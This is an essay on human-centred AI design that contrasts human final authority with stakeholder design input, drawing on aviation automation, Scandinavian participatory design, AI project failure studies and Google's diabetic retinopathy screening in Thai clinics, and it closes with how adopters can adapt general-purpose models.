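# Human-Centred AI Design: Final Authority, Design Input and Models Built Before Their Users Are Known

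## What human-centred AI design asks for

Human-centred AI design is an approach to building and using artificial intelligence that starts from the people who will work with a system or live with its decisions. Its advocates demand that people keep final authority over what an AI system decides, and that those who use the system or feel its effects have design input. Final authority means the right and the practical ability to accept, change or reject what a system proposes or does. Design input means influence over what a system is for, how its makers build it and whether they build it at all.

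People exercise final authority while the system runs, usually one case at a time. Design input comes mostly before and during building, when the purpose, data and screens can still change.

People can easily have final authority over an AI system without having had any input into its design, and the reverse. Suppose a hospital buys finished software to read mammograms, the X-ray images in which doctors look for breast cancer, and lets its radiologists overrule any reading. The radiologists have final authority, but neither they nor the patients had any influence on what the software flags, how it shows its findings or whether the hospital needed it. Now suppose that radiologists and patients spend a year working through those questions with the developer, and agree that the system should send out clear results without a doctor looking at them. They have had plenty of design input, but nobody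 has final authority over a clear result.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most terms for final authority refer to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. Humans in command decide whether, when and how to use the system, and can withdraw it.

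Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate the terms with clinical trials. A human is in the loop when software screens candidates for a trial and a researcher reviews its selections. A human is on the loop when software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes to a person only the cases it cannot handle, such as those where the seriousness or cause is in doubt.

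Writers use terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Many definitions go back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. The group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) defines being in the loop as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. But being able to intervene in a decision is different from having to approve it. The group's definition of "on the loop" covers intervention during the design cycle as well as monitoring, so it includes some design input even though the term seems to be about final authority.

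Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which is whether the system could still produce a decision without the person. If it could not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it could, but the person can stop or change the result, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. They apply the test to a well-known scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. This single step on the scale makes a large difference if the person has fallen asleep, because at level five nothing happens and at level six the machine acts.

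A compulsory signature counts as a gate on this test, even if signing has become routine. One person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop), may override the car's choice of route (on the loop), and cannot react fast enough to correct emergency braking, though they may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux also count someone who reads the system's logs once a week as "on the loop". This reviewer can improve later decisions but has no final authority, in any useful sense, over those that have already taken effect.

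Being in command is broader and compatible with either of the other positions. A hospital board can be in command of a system whether a doctor approves each output or only watches. Kandikatla and Radeljić blur this distinction somewhat. Their example of humans in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a program's predictions of safety risks in a trial, but by the gate test that researcher is a human in the loop. The people in command would be those who could stop the trial from using the program.

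### The stakeholders

A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, answers for it or is subject to the effects of its decisions. A high-stakes system, one whose errors can cost someone their health, liberty or livelihood, has at least five kinds:

- the operator, who works with the output, such as a radiologist, a pilot or a welfare caseworker;
- the manager, who decides to adopt the system and sets the rules for its use;
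- the affected person, such as a patient, a passenger or a benefit claimant;
- the developer, who builds the model or system;
- the regulator, who sets conditions for its use and enforces them.

The manager acts for the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The roles can overlap, as when a patient who consults a diagnostic app at home is both operator and affected person. Usually they do not, and the operator who has the final say on a case is rarely the person who suffers if it goes wrong.

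The affected person is also the easiest to leave out. The High-Level Expert Group on AI calls such people "subjects" and encourages the involvement of all relevant stakeholders. But its examples of who might complete its assessment include no subjects, only designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers.

### Aviation and the pilot in command

Aviation did much to shape the demand for final authority. By the 1930s the industry considered autopilots essential for long flights, and by the 1980s computers had taken over enough navigation and systems work for airlines to fly large aircraft with a crew of two instead of three. Accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen, but *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA memorandum, described a new class of accident that arose from the interaction between crews and their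 automation.

In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The system that should have warned them did not work, and 154 people died. A similar combination preceded a Delta crash at Dallas a year later. In other cases the automation worked as designed, but in the wrong circumstances. An Aeromexico jet climbing on autopilot in 1979 lost speed until it stalled, probably because the crew had selected a mode that held the rate of climb instead of the airspeed. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot's corrections masked the approaching loss of control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500 before he regained control.

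Investigators mostly blamed the crews for skipping a checklist or failing to watch their instruments. Billings did not dispute that, but he suggested that usually reliable automation may have changed how the crews behaved. In practice, they had come to rely primarily on devices that manufacturers had installed as a backup.

The industry had noticed the pattern too. In 1989 the Air Transport Association, the trade body of US airlines, put automation at the top of a national plan on human factors. Airlines and manufacturers had for years assumed that they should automate as much as possible, and the association now doubted this. Its basic complaint was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation", meaning an account of when a task should go to the machine and when to the pilot. Billings wrote his memorandum largely in response.

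He defined human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". This definition excludes fully autonomous systems, because no human has a critical role in them once their designers have finished.

Billings starts from the premise that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations accordingly give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to carry out that responsibility. From this Billings takes his axiom that the human operator must be in command. The rest of his argument is a chain of conditions that must hold for the operator to have real command.

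Billings argued that a pilot must be actively involved to command, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the machines that fly it. An involved pilot must also be informed, because decisions made without information "approach randomness", though he warned that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation because it can fail. This requires the automation to be predictable, since a pilot can recognise abnormal behaviour only by comparing it with normal behaviour. Billings added that automated systems should monitor the pilot, because people fail too, and that each party needs information about what the others intend. For example, a warning device with no record of the planned route cannot detect a departure from it.

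Billings argued for keeping a pilot because people pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, whereas computers could do such things only in narrow, well-understood domains. That was a judgement about the machines of 1991, and better machines could overturn it. The premise about responsibility does not depend on that judgement. As long as the law makes a particular person answer for the flight, there is a case for giving that person the means to direct it.

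Billings also anticipated the distinction between gate and switch. He suggested "management by consent", in which the automation waits for the pilot's agreement, rather than "management by exception", in which it proceeds unless the pilot objects. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to keep the pilot's consent from becoming perfunctory.

### Scandinavia and the right to a say

The demand for design input has a separate origin in Scandinavian factories and trade unions. In *News from Nowhere*, Stewart-Halevy traces it to four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories where, from 1970, computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers studied how automation was affecting workers and workplaces. A central figure was Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist who co-developed SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language. *Bringing Design to Software* describes how he worked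 with union leaders and members towards a national agreement that gave unions the right to take part in decisions about the design and deployment of new workplace technology.

According to Bauhaus Dessau, Nygaard's project with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union ran from 1971 to 1973. DEMOS followed in Sweden (1975–79) and DUE in Denmark (1977–80), and UTOPIA, another influential project, began in 1980. The method that grew out of this work became known as participatory design, in which future users share in design decisions. Earlier practice had been to study users or hand them a finished system.

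It was motivated by a worry about skill. Factory and office routines had been automated for some time, but by the late 1970s computers were reaching work that required training or craftsmanship, and had begun to enter nursing (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, *Participatory AI*, 2025). Unions feared that the new systems would replace their members or leave them with emptier jobs.

The answer was political. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn, who was part of the movement, describes a strong commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that employees should share in decisions about how their workplace runs. On this view, workers should have a say in the tools that change their work because it is their work, even if this didn't improve the tools.

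Participatory designers argued from knowledge as well as from rights. Skilled workers know things about their jobs that designers do not, and designers know what the technology could do, so each has to teach the other, which participatory designers call mutual learning. They also preferred to think of a computer as a tool for a skilled person to use, while the dominant approach of the time treated it as an autonomous system that people had to fit into.

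Billings addressed pilots as well as the designers and purchasers of aircraft, and he insisted that automation meet the legitimate needs of all of them. Still, he mainly treated the pilot as someone for whom others design. The Scandinavian unions, by contrast, wanted their members present when design decisions were made. They expected conflict there, since an employer and a workforce may want different things from the same machine. They focused on how the tool was designed, and much less on who may overrule it in use.

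### Two demands under one name

"Human-centred AI" (or "human-centric", in European policy) came to cover both human oversight of AI systems and stakeholder participation in their design. *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission's research service, adopts the expert group's definition that human values should be central to how AI systems are "developed, deployed, used and monitored". This covers building a system as well as operating it. The expert group's checklist also includes both demands, with human oversight under "human agency" and stakeholder participation under "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness".

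Faculty at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) proposed replacing the phrase "human in the loop" with "AI in the loop", with humans in charge and software assisting. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) explains that practitioners who speak of a "human in the loop" tend to picture a model that essentially runs by itself, with occasional human input. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and medicine, contrasted a machine that makes the diagnosis with "a doctor who has a useful AI assistant". He argued that human control should be the default and autonomous systems a rare exception.

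A doctor who hears the assistant's advice and then decides is still a gate, so the reversal does not add a position to the three above. It does treat the work as the doctor's own process, in which the software should be included only if it is useful. Altman also wanted communities to set expectations for AI systems and monitor them, which brings in design input. He and his colleague James Landay left open how engineers should do this. Altman wondered whether "human-centred" could become a clear set of design principles, and Landay whether it needed an entirely new design process.

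Elmqvist and colleagues think the merger has been lopsided. They say existing frameworks for human-centred AI concentrate on usability and reliability and treat people only as end-users, never as co-designers. This leaves out the unions' question of who controls the development and for whose benefit. The complaint is fair against the "AI in the loop" slogan taken alone, since a doctor can be in charge of an assistant that no doctor helped to design.

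### The lifecycle and the unknown user

Both demands attach to particular moments in a system's life. The High-Level Expert Group on AI starts its account of the lifecycle with the analysis of requirements. With the original proposal placed in front, the stages are:

1. Proposal: someone identifies a need and suggests an AI system to meet it.
2. Building: the developer sets requirements, collects data and trains the model.
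3. Testing: the developer and the deployer check the system against its purpose.
4. Deployment: the deployer installs it and prepares the staff.
5. Use: people work with the system, monitor it and maintain it.
6. Retirement: the deployer withdraws it.

Real projects return to earlier stages, and a failed test may lead to a redesign. The first three stages offer the most opportunity for design input. Final authority over individual decisions applies in the fifth stage, while the people in command have choices to make from the proposal to the system's retirement.

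All of this assumes that somebody knows who the users are. Billings could say what a pilot needs to be told because he knew how pilots are trained and what a cockpit looks like. The metalworkers could help design their tools because the factory, the union and the job already existed. The third problem is that this knowledge is missing for a general-purpose model, which a developer trains on broad data without a single use in mind and others later adapt to many uses. The developer builds the model before anyone proposes a specific use, so when design input would matter most, there is no identifiable group to invite and no operator whose final say the developer could plan for.

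## Why models are built before their use is known, and how to test for a need first

Teams often start building a model before anyone has worked out who needs the result and how good it would have to be. General-purpose models are an extreme case, but this also happens with much narrower models, such as those that rank sales prospects or read eye scans. Researchers, data scientists, managers and model developers all have ordinary reasons to begin with the model.

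### Four reasons to start with the model

Academic careers depend on publications, and the easiest way to show in a paper that a method works is to beat earlier methods on a benchmark, a fixed dataset with an agreed way of scoring. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, criticised this practice in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012). She reviewed the previous year's papers at one of the field's main conferences and found that only one of the 148 with experiments interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Over a third of the 148 used a standard public collection of datasets, which includes measurements of iris flowers and descriptions of mushrooms. Wagstaff argued that a score means little without a use, since 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for sorting irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

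Her count is from an earlier period of the field, but the incentive seems to have lasted. The American research organisation RAND interviewed academics and industry engineers for its 2024 study, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*. *AI Apocalypse*, a trade blog's summary, quotes the study's finding that academics did not consider a project successful unless it led to a publication. Academics who judge success this way have little reason to ask whether a clinic or a welfare office wants the model.

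In companies, the available data often determines which problem a team works on. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a corporate data science team whose client sold car dealers the details of people who might buy a car on credit. The client wanted better "lead quality". No dataset recorded quality, so the team tried one substitute after another and ended up predicting whether a person's credit score was above a cutoff. Each substitution was a reasonable response to missing data, but together they changed which buyers the dealers would hear about, without anyone deliberately deciding to change this.

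RAND's interviewees described simpler forms of the same problem. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* notes that an online shop may have logged which links its customers clicked, but not which other items were on the screen or what the customers had searched for. A model trained on that log can't learn which items customers saw but didn't choose.

Some people think an AI project should start from the data. Arijit Sengupta runs Aible, which sells software for building AI models. In *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, Kahn (2022) reports his view that customers who are simply asked what they want "ask for the flying car from Back to the Future". Aible looks at the customer's data first and then offers a list of realistic options. Sengupta has a point, since a need can't become an AI project until there is obtainable data to serve it. But the list will only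 contain problems that somebody has already measured, usually for another purpose, and the people the system would affect may have quite different ones.

Models are also built too early because managers ask for AI before they have named a problem, many of them after seeing an impressive demonstration or hearing a sales pitch. The staff who could correct them often don't. *Avoid ML Failures by Asking the Right Questions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests this is because employees may try to signal competence by seeming to know everything already. Data scientists therefore hold back their questions, and their business colleagues don't know which facts to volunteer. General-purpose tools make it even easier to skip asking what problem needs solving. *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, by the consultancy Gartner, describes a "productivity trap" in which organisations hand out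 such tools without defining a workflow for them.

A model's stated purpose may reflect the needs of only one of the parties it affects. Aible and the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which university data science students competed against tenth-graders to decide when a 400-bed hospital should discharge its patients. Both sides had the records of 56,000 anonymised patients, and the winner was whoever made the hospital the most money. According to Sengupta, the school pupils, who used Aible's software, won easily every time because the university students focused on accurate predictions instead of money. This is a vendor's account of a contest involving its own product. Even if the account is accurate, the contest measured need only by the hospital's finances, so a patient sent home too early counted only as the cost of a readmission.

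The fourth and best reason is economic. Training a large model costs a great deal once, while adapting it to another task costs much less. Suppose (the figures are invented) that training costs $100 million and each adaptation costs $100,000. The model would cost $100.1 million if it had only one use, but $200,000 per use if it had a thousand. It therefore makes sense for a developer to train first and look for uses later, even though the people affected by a particular use can then take part only in the adaptation. The deployer has to determine whether there is a need before adapting the model to a task.

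### RAND's five root causes

RAND's researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience of building AI models. RAND sorted their accounts into five root causes of failure:

1. People misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem. A business leader asks for an algorithm to set a product's price, for example, and the data scientists build one that sells the most items, when the company needed the price with the best profit margin.
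2. The organisation lacks the data to train an adequate model. Managers may believe they have excellent data because they receive weekly sales reports, without realising that the reports may not suit a new purpose.
3. The team cares more about using new technology than about solving a real problem. One interviewee's teams sometimes had orders to apply AI to data whose few dominant patterns "could have quickly been captured by a few simple if-then rules".
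4. The organisation has not invested in the infrastructure to manage data and run a finished model. Some interviewees had seen models that worked in testing but could not run on the systems the company actually used.
5. The problem is too hard for AI to solve.

The first and third causes are plain cases of building without an established need, and RAND's report calls misunderstandings about a project's purpose the most common reason for failure. Engineers share the blame with managers because they like to use the newest methods even where simpler ones would do. RAND's report covers these "bottom-up" failures under a separate heading.

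Many of the people RAND interviewed disliked how their companies applied agile development, which divides software work into short fixed periods called sprints. Exploring a dataset to find out whether it can answer the question takes an unpredictable amount of time, so it fits badly into a sprint. A team working in sprints has an incentive to skip this step, which might show that the project is pointless. RAND advised leaders to choose problems they would be willing to assign a team to for at least a year.

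RAND's 65 interviews are good evidence of how a project goes wrong, since an engineer who was there can explain which misunderstanding led to which useless model, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of the interviewees were engineers without management duties, who may be inclined to blame leaders. Executives might well have said that engineers don't listen. RAND also asked why projects fail, so the interviews don't show how many successful projects had a muddled purpose and bad data too.

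A study using a different method reached a similar conclusion. Arvind Karunakaran, an engineering professor at Stanford, and two colleagues embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. They watched projects as they happened instead of relying on people's memories of failures. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Karunakaran traces the shortcomings to the very early contact between developers and other employees. The study covers only one company, but it makes RAND's first cause less likely to be just a complaint from engineers.

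### Where "80 per cent fail" comes from

RAND's study says that "by some estimates" more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. This is the study's most quoted number, but RAND did not produce it. Its own interviews were about the causes of failure and could not have produced a rate.

The number most likely comes from the Fortune newsletter in which Kahn profiled Sengupta. Kahn mentions "a slew of recent surveys" in which business leaders put the failure rate at between 83 and 92 per cent, but doesn't name the surveys or say what the leaders counted as failure. He uses the number to support Sengupta, who sells a remedy for failed AI projects. In RTInsights' *Why Do AI Projects Fail*, Sengupta gives 90 per cent and credits it to "BCG MIT".

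Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces a rival figure of 85 per cent to a 2018 press release in which Gartner predicted that, through 2022, 85 per cent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams. Later writers turned this forecast about biased results into a finding that 85 per cent of projects fail to deliver.

Repetition has made these numbers look more exact. MyBusinessFuture's *RAND und Gartner enthüllen Produktivitätslücke* reports that 80.3 per cent of company AI projects fail to deliver their business value, and credits RAND. But RAND's study did not count projects, so it cannot support a figure that precise.

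Newer figures are only slightly more reliable. In August 2025, an MIT report that 95 per cent of company AI pilots fail drove down the shares of many technology companies (Kahn, 2025, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*). Kahn thought the reasons for failure mattered more than the rate, because the report attributed the failures more to companies' choices than to the technology. In 2026 Tom Zehren, who heads the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, called the report "an eight-page marketing memo" and "terrible research", according to CoderLegion's *The 95% Enterprise AI Failure Stat Is Wrong*. Zehren's firm sells research to the same audience, so he is not neutral either.

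Gartner now says that by the end of 2025 organisations had abandoned at least half of their generative AI projects after the proof of concept, the small trial that checks whether an idea can work. It mentions an analysis of hundreds of implementations but does not explain how it counted, and it sells advice on avoiding the problem. The figure is also hard to interpret, because a proof of concept is meant to show cheaply whether to go on, and a company that drops half its ideas at that point may be doing well. An interviewee who works for a drug company makes a similar argument in Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, saying that over 80 per cent of vaccines fail and that nobody treats this as a scandal.

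The most useful recent figures come from an April 2026 Gartner finding about AI projects in IT infrastructure, reported by MyBusinessFuture. About 28 per cent of projects delivered the promised return, one in five failed outright, and roughly half fell in between. The failure rate is therefore 20 per cent, or 72 per cent if disappointing projects count as failures. The finding covers a single business function and relies on managers' reports. It is fair to say that AI projects often disappoint, but nobody seems to know how often, so the case for testing a need first has to be based on how projects go wrong instead.

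### Google's eye-screening model in Thailand

The best-documented case is a deep learning model that Google developed to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the back of the eye. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors don't treat it in time. Deep learning models are trained on large numbers of examples.

The model did very well on stored images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The model caught 97 per cent of the cases that needed a referral, while the programme's human graders caught 74 per cent, and it raised only slightly more false alarms. The test was more realistic than most because it used real screening photographs, but it included only "gradable" images, which left out any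 that were too dark or blurred to assess.

The Thai clinics also had a real need for faster answers. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, who was usually off-site. Many nurses could tell that an eye looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, then waited another one to two weeks for answers. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message but still usually waited days. A machine that gave a reliable answer while the patient was still in the room would clearly have been useful.

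Google worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health to study the model in clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what the researchers learned from observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics.

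The model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain standard, to keep its readings accurate. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the model rejected an image, they had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed healthy eyes and the trips were unnecessary. They spent time retaking or editing the images in the hope that the model would accept them.

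Slow internet connections caused a separate delay in several clinics, because the system uploaded each image to remote computers for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The nurses also had hopes for the system that had little to do with its test-set accuracy. Some wanted to learn from it to read images better. Others expected it to back them up in front of doctors who dismissed their judgement. "They don't believe us," one told the researchers. A developer who knew only that clinics needed faster readings would probably not have thought of that use, which might call for a different screen that records the nurse's reading before showing the machine's.

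Beede and colleagues recommended changes to both the system and the clinics. They did this work before and alongside a formal trial of the model's accuracy, so they learned about the clinics before any wide roll-out.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports good results from a trial of 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was right about whether patients had sight-threatening disease in 94.7 per cent of cases, and the specialists who checked its work were right in 93.5 per cent. It caught 91.4 per cent of patients with sight-threatening disease, while the specialists caught 84.8 per cent. The two were almost equally good at identifying patients who did not have it.

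So the same model could match specialists in a trial and still send people home with only an appointment elsewhere. The trial marked 31.5 per cent of patients for referral, but this total combined disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many had to travel because of a bad photograph. Specialists also reread every image as a safety measure. This was sensible, but it meant that the trial could hardly show any saving of specialists' time. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepted that the system was robust. The questions it listed as still open included whether the system saves specialists' time and whether patients who get a result on the spot are more likely to go to their follow-up appointment.

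The evidence shows a serious need and a capable model, so I think people are wrong when they tell this story as one about a model that nobody needed. The developer didn't know about the lighting, the connection, the pace of work or the burden of a wasted journey. A test for need therefore has to cover the setting as well as the problem.

### The case for building first

A reasonable argument against this caution is that requiring a named user in advance might have stopped work on the laser. When Theodore Maiman built the first working one in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers are now used to read barcodes, carry telephone calls through glass fibre and correct eyesight.

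Users also can't easily ask for something they have never seen. The language model GPT-3 came with no instructions to help novelists, but other developers built writing software on top of it, and by 2022 the novelist Joanna Penn was using one of these programs as an "extended thesaurus". In the summer of 2022, OpenAI was inviting a million people to try DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions. Artists and design teams had already begun using it, but its commercial uses were still largely a guess. Interviews with novelists and illustrators in 2015 would probably not have led to either product.

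I think the argument's main claim is right that, for a technology with many possible uses, some building has to happen before anyone has identified a particular need. One weakness in the argument is that people remember the laser and forget the inventions that never found a use.

The reasons for building a model before its use is known don't justify using it on a particular group of people without checking first. If the program's suggestions are bad, Penn can close it and lose only a few minutes. But a patient in Pathum Thani whose photograph is too dark loses a day's work and had no part in the decision to try the system. Exploration does little harm when the people who try the tool can judge it and stop using it. The vaccine comparison supports checking first, since drug companies expect most candidates to fail and therefore test them in stages.

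A team also doesn't need a finished system to show people something new. The Scandinavian UTOPIA project let newspaper typographers try out mock-ups of future workstations made of cardboard and plywood. A team today can go further, because it can set up an existing general-purpose model as a stand-in for the planned system within an afternoon. The objection that people can't imagine tools that don't exist yet is therefore weaker than it was, at least for ordinary workplace software.

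### A test to run before building

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena et al., 2025) offers a method for finding risks while a project is still an idea and its plan is easy to change. It defines a mismatch as a gap between the performance a model can realistically reach and the performance the task requires. Saxena and colleagues analysed 774 cases of AI use, identified the factors that made such gaps dangerous, and arranged them in seven matrices. Each matrix shows which combinations of factors carry a high risk.

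The central comparison is easy to try on the Thai clinics. Before installation it would have looked roughly like this:

| | What the clinics required | What was realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting disease | At least as good as the existing graders | Better than the graders on clear images |
| Image quality | Readings from photographs taken quickly, often in poor light | Refusal of images below a set standard |
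| Speed | An answer before the patient left | An upload over a connection that was slow in several clinics |
| Failed readings | A decision that did not cost the patient a day | A trip to a specialist elsewhere |
| Catching errors | Someone able to notice a wrong answer | Nurses who could spot an abnormal eye but often not grade it |

The model passes comfortably on the first row, the one the laboratory test had measured. The problems were in the other rows, and none of those required a trained model to investigate. Somebody could have taken a few hundred photographs in the clinics, asked a specialist how many were clear enough, and timed some uploads.

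The table also helps a team judge whether a partial success is good enough. To simplify slightly, if 100 patients each have one photograph, under the old routine all of them wait a week or more, and only those whom the ophthalmologist refers have to travel. With the new system, nearly 80 get an answer that morning and a little over 20 have to travel, whether or not anything is wrong with their eyes. Whether that is better depends on how bad a wasted journey is compared with two weeks of waiting, and patients know more about that than the developer does. In principle, the clinic could also simply send rejected photographs to the ophthalmologist by the old email route. A team that filled in the fourth row beforehand would have had a good chance of thinking of this.

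A public agency considering an AI system has to look beyond performance, because it may have legal duties towards the people it scores, and those people usually can't turn to a competitor. Kawakami and colleagues (2024) developed *The Situate AI Guidebook* for this situation, working with agency leaders, AI developers, front-line workers and community advocates from four US public agencies and three advocacy groups. The guidebook is a set of questions for people in these roles to discuss together before the agency decides whether to go ahead. The questions cover four topics: the goals and intended use of the system, social and legal considerations, limits of the data and the modelling, and the organisation's ability to govern the system.

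Suppose a city housing office wants a model to rank applications for emergency housing. Under goals and use, the office would have to say which decision the ranking should improve and whether caseworkers find ranking difficult. If the problem is a shortage of flats, a better ranking will not house more people. The social and legal questions are who might lose out and whether the office could justify a refusal to the applicant. On data, the office probably has records of whom it housed but not of who needed housing most, so a model trained on them would learn past decisions along with their faults, which is the problem Passi and Barocas describe. Governance questions include who will check the model a year later and who has the power to switch it off.

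The discussion format matters because participants know different things. A caseworker may know that the records are unreliable, and a manager may know that there is no money for maintenance. But an agency can hold the discussion and then do what it had already planned, because the list of questions doesn't require anyone to accept the answers.

The evidence for both methods is still limited. *AI Mismatches* supports its matrices with case studies, and the guidebook came from workshops with people who wanted something like it. Neither tests whether teams that use the method drop the right projects. Teams may also drop too many, because estimates of realistic performance can be out of date within a year. Even so, a few days of questions and test photographs cost much less than a failed installation, so the methods don't have to work very often to be worth using.

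### Answers that should stop a project

A test is only useful if some results would end the project, and a team will find it easier to accept them if it agrees on them at the start. The cases above suggest these:

- Nobody can name the task that would change, or a person doing that task who wants it to. "We need to use AI" is not a task.
- A few written rules, more staff or a better form would solve the problem about as well. RAND's interviewee with the if-then rules was in this position.
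- The only available measure of success can improve while the real purpose suffers. Sengupta gives the example of a model that picks out likely buyers. It can raise its accuracy by naming only the surest prospects, and if the company keeps retraining it on those who buy, the pool of customers shrinks until the business is in danger.
- The data records something other than what the system is supposed to predict, and the people affected would not accept the substitute if someone explained it to them.
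- Realistic performance in the actual setting falls short of what the task requires, and nobody has a workable plan for the cases in which the system fails.
- The errors would fall on people who cannot notice them, contest them or go elsewhere.
- The organisation will not pay for anyone to maintain and check the system after it is installed.

Some of these answers can change. If current models perform too poorly, the question is worth revisiting when better ones appear. In some of the Thai clinics, a brighter lamp or a faster connection might have been enough. A deployer can also find money for maintenance. But a more capable model would not help the housing office if the office is short of flats.

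## Adapting a general-purpose model whose users were unknown

A hospital that has established a need may choose a general-purpose language model to meet it. Its doctors and patients had no say in how the model turned out, but they can still influence much of what the hospital builds around it. The same is true for any other adopter, meaning an organisation that fits a general-purpose model to its own work.

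### What comes with the model and what the adopter can change

The hospital can't change the model's training data and usually can't inspect it either. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a study of AI in journalism, lists training data, model design, training objectives and the timing of updates among the things often out of reach for the professionals who have to use these tools. Open models help a little because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a copy. But as Tseng, Young and colleagues point out in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (2025), these developers typically keep the datasets private, and the models are too large for most outsiders to audit.

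The model also has default behaviour, such as its tone and how readily it refuses requests. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as arriving "already aligned" with the values of the companies that made them, and a hospital may want something different.

How far the hospital can depart from the defaults depends on the developer's rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on a model can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. The defaults include tone and format. They also include truthfulness and objectivity, but only an explicit instruction can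 override those two. So the hospital could make the model write in the clipped style of its records, but it could not switch off a hard rule, even if the rule got in the way of its toxicologists' questions about poisons.

OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully follow the document, because training can lag behind the text or teach the models something unintended. The document is useful to adopters because it describes what OpenAI wants a model to do, but they still need to test the model.

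The adopter has these things to work with:

- Instructions: text that the system sends to the model with every request, such as "write the note under these five headings".
- Connected data: documents that the system looks up, so that answers draw on the hospital's own guidelines.
- Fine-tuning: further training on the adopter's examples. This alters the model, but much of what it learned earlier remains, including its biases.
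- Interface: what users see and have to do, for example whether a doctor must sign a draft before it enters the record.
- Permitted uses: who may use the system, and for what.

Anyone who knows the work can help decide on the interface and the permitted uses, without understanding how the model functions.

### The participatory ceiling

Developers could, in principle, consult affected people before training a model. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that there is a "participatory ceiling", an inherent limit on how far the people a model affects can shape it if it is meant to suit almost every use.

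They argue, in part, that meaningful input needs a context. People have useful things to contribute because they know a particular place and the work done there, but a universal model isn't tied to any one place. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who has to decide whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" is the more important value for a language model. She can answer, but she will draw on very little of what she knows. If she has to decide whether to use an AI tutor in her own classroom, she can consider which pupils would learn from it and which would just copy its answers.

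The argument is also about incentives. The companies that own the largest models answer to shareholders. They have stressed that they are not liable for what others do with their products, so they have less reason to find out who might be harmed. A company that invites in an advocacy group also gives it a chance to criticise. Public ownership wouldn't remove the ceiling, according to Suresh and colleagues, because a government or an open-source community that built a universal model would still make decisions centrally, far from where people use it.

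The lack of context makes people's input less informed, but a developer could still treat their votes as binding. Developers don't do this because they lack an incentive, which a law or a large enough group of customers could create. "Inherent" therefore describes the lack of context better than the lack of incentive. The evidence also came from a review of selected projects, which can show that developers had not shared much power but not that they never could.

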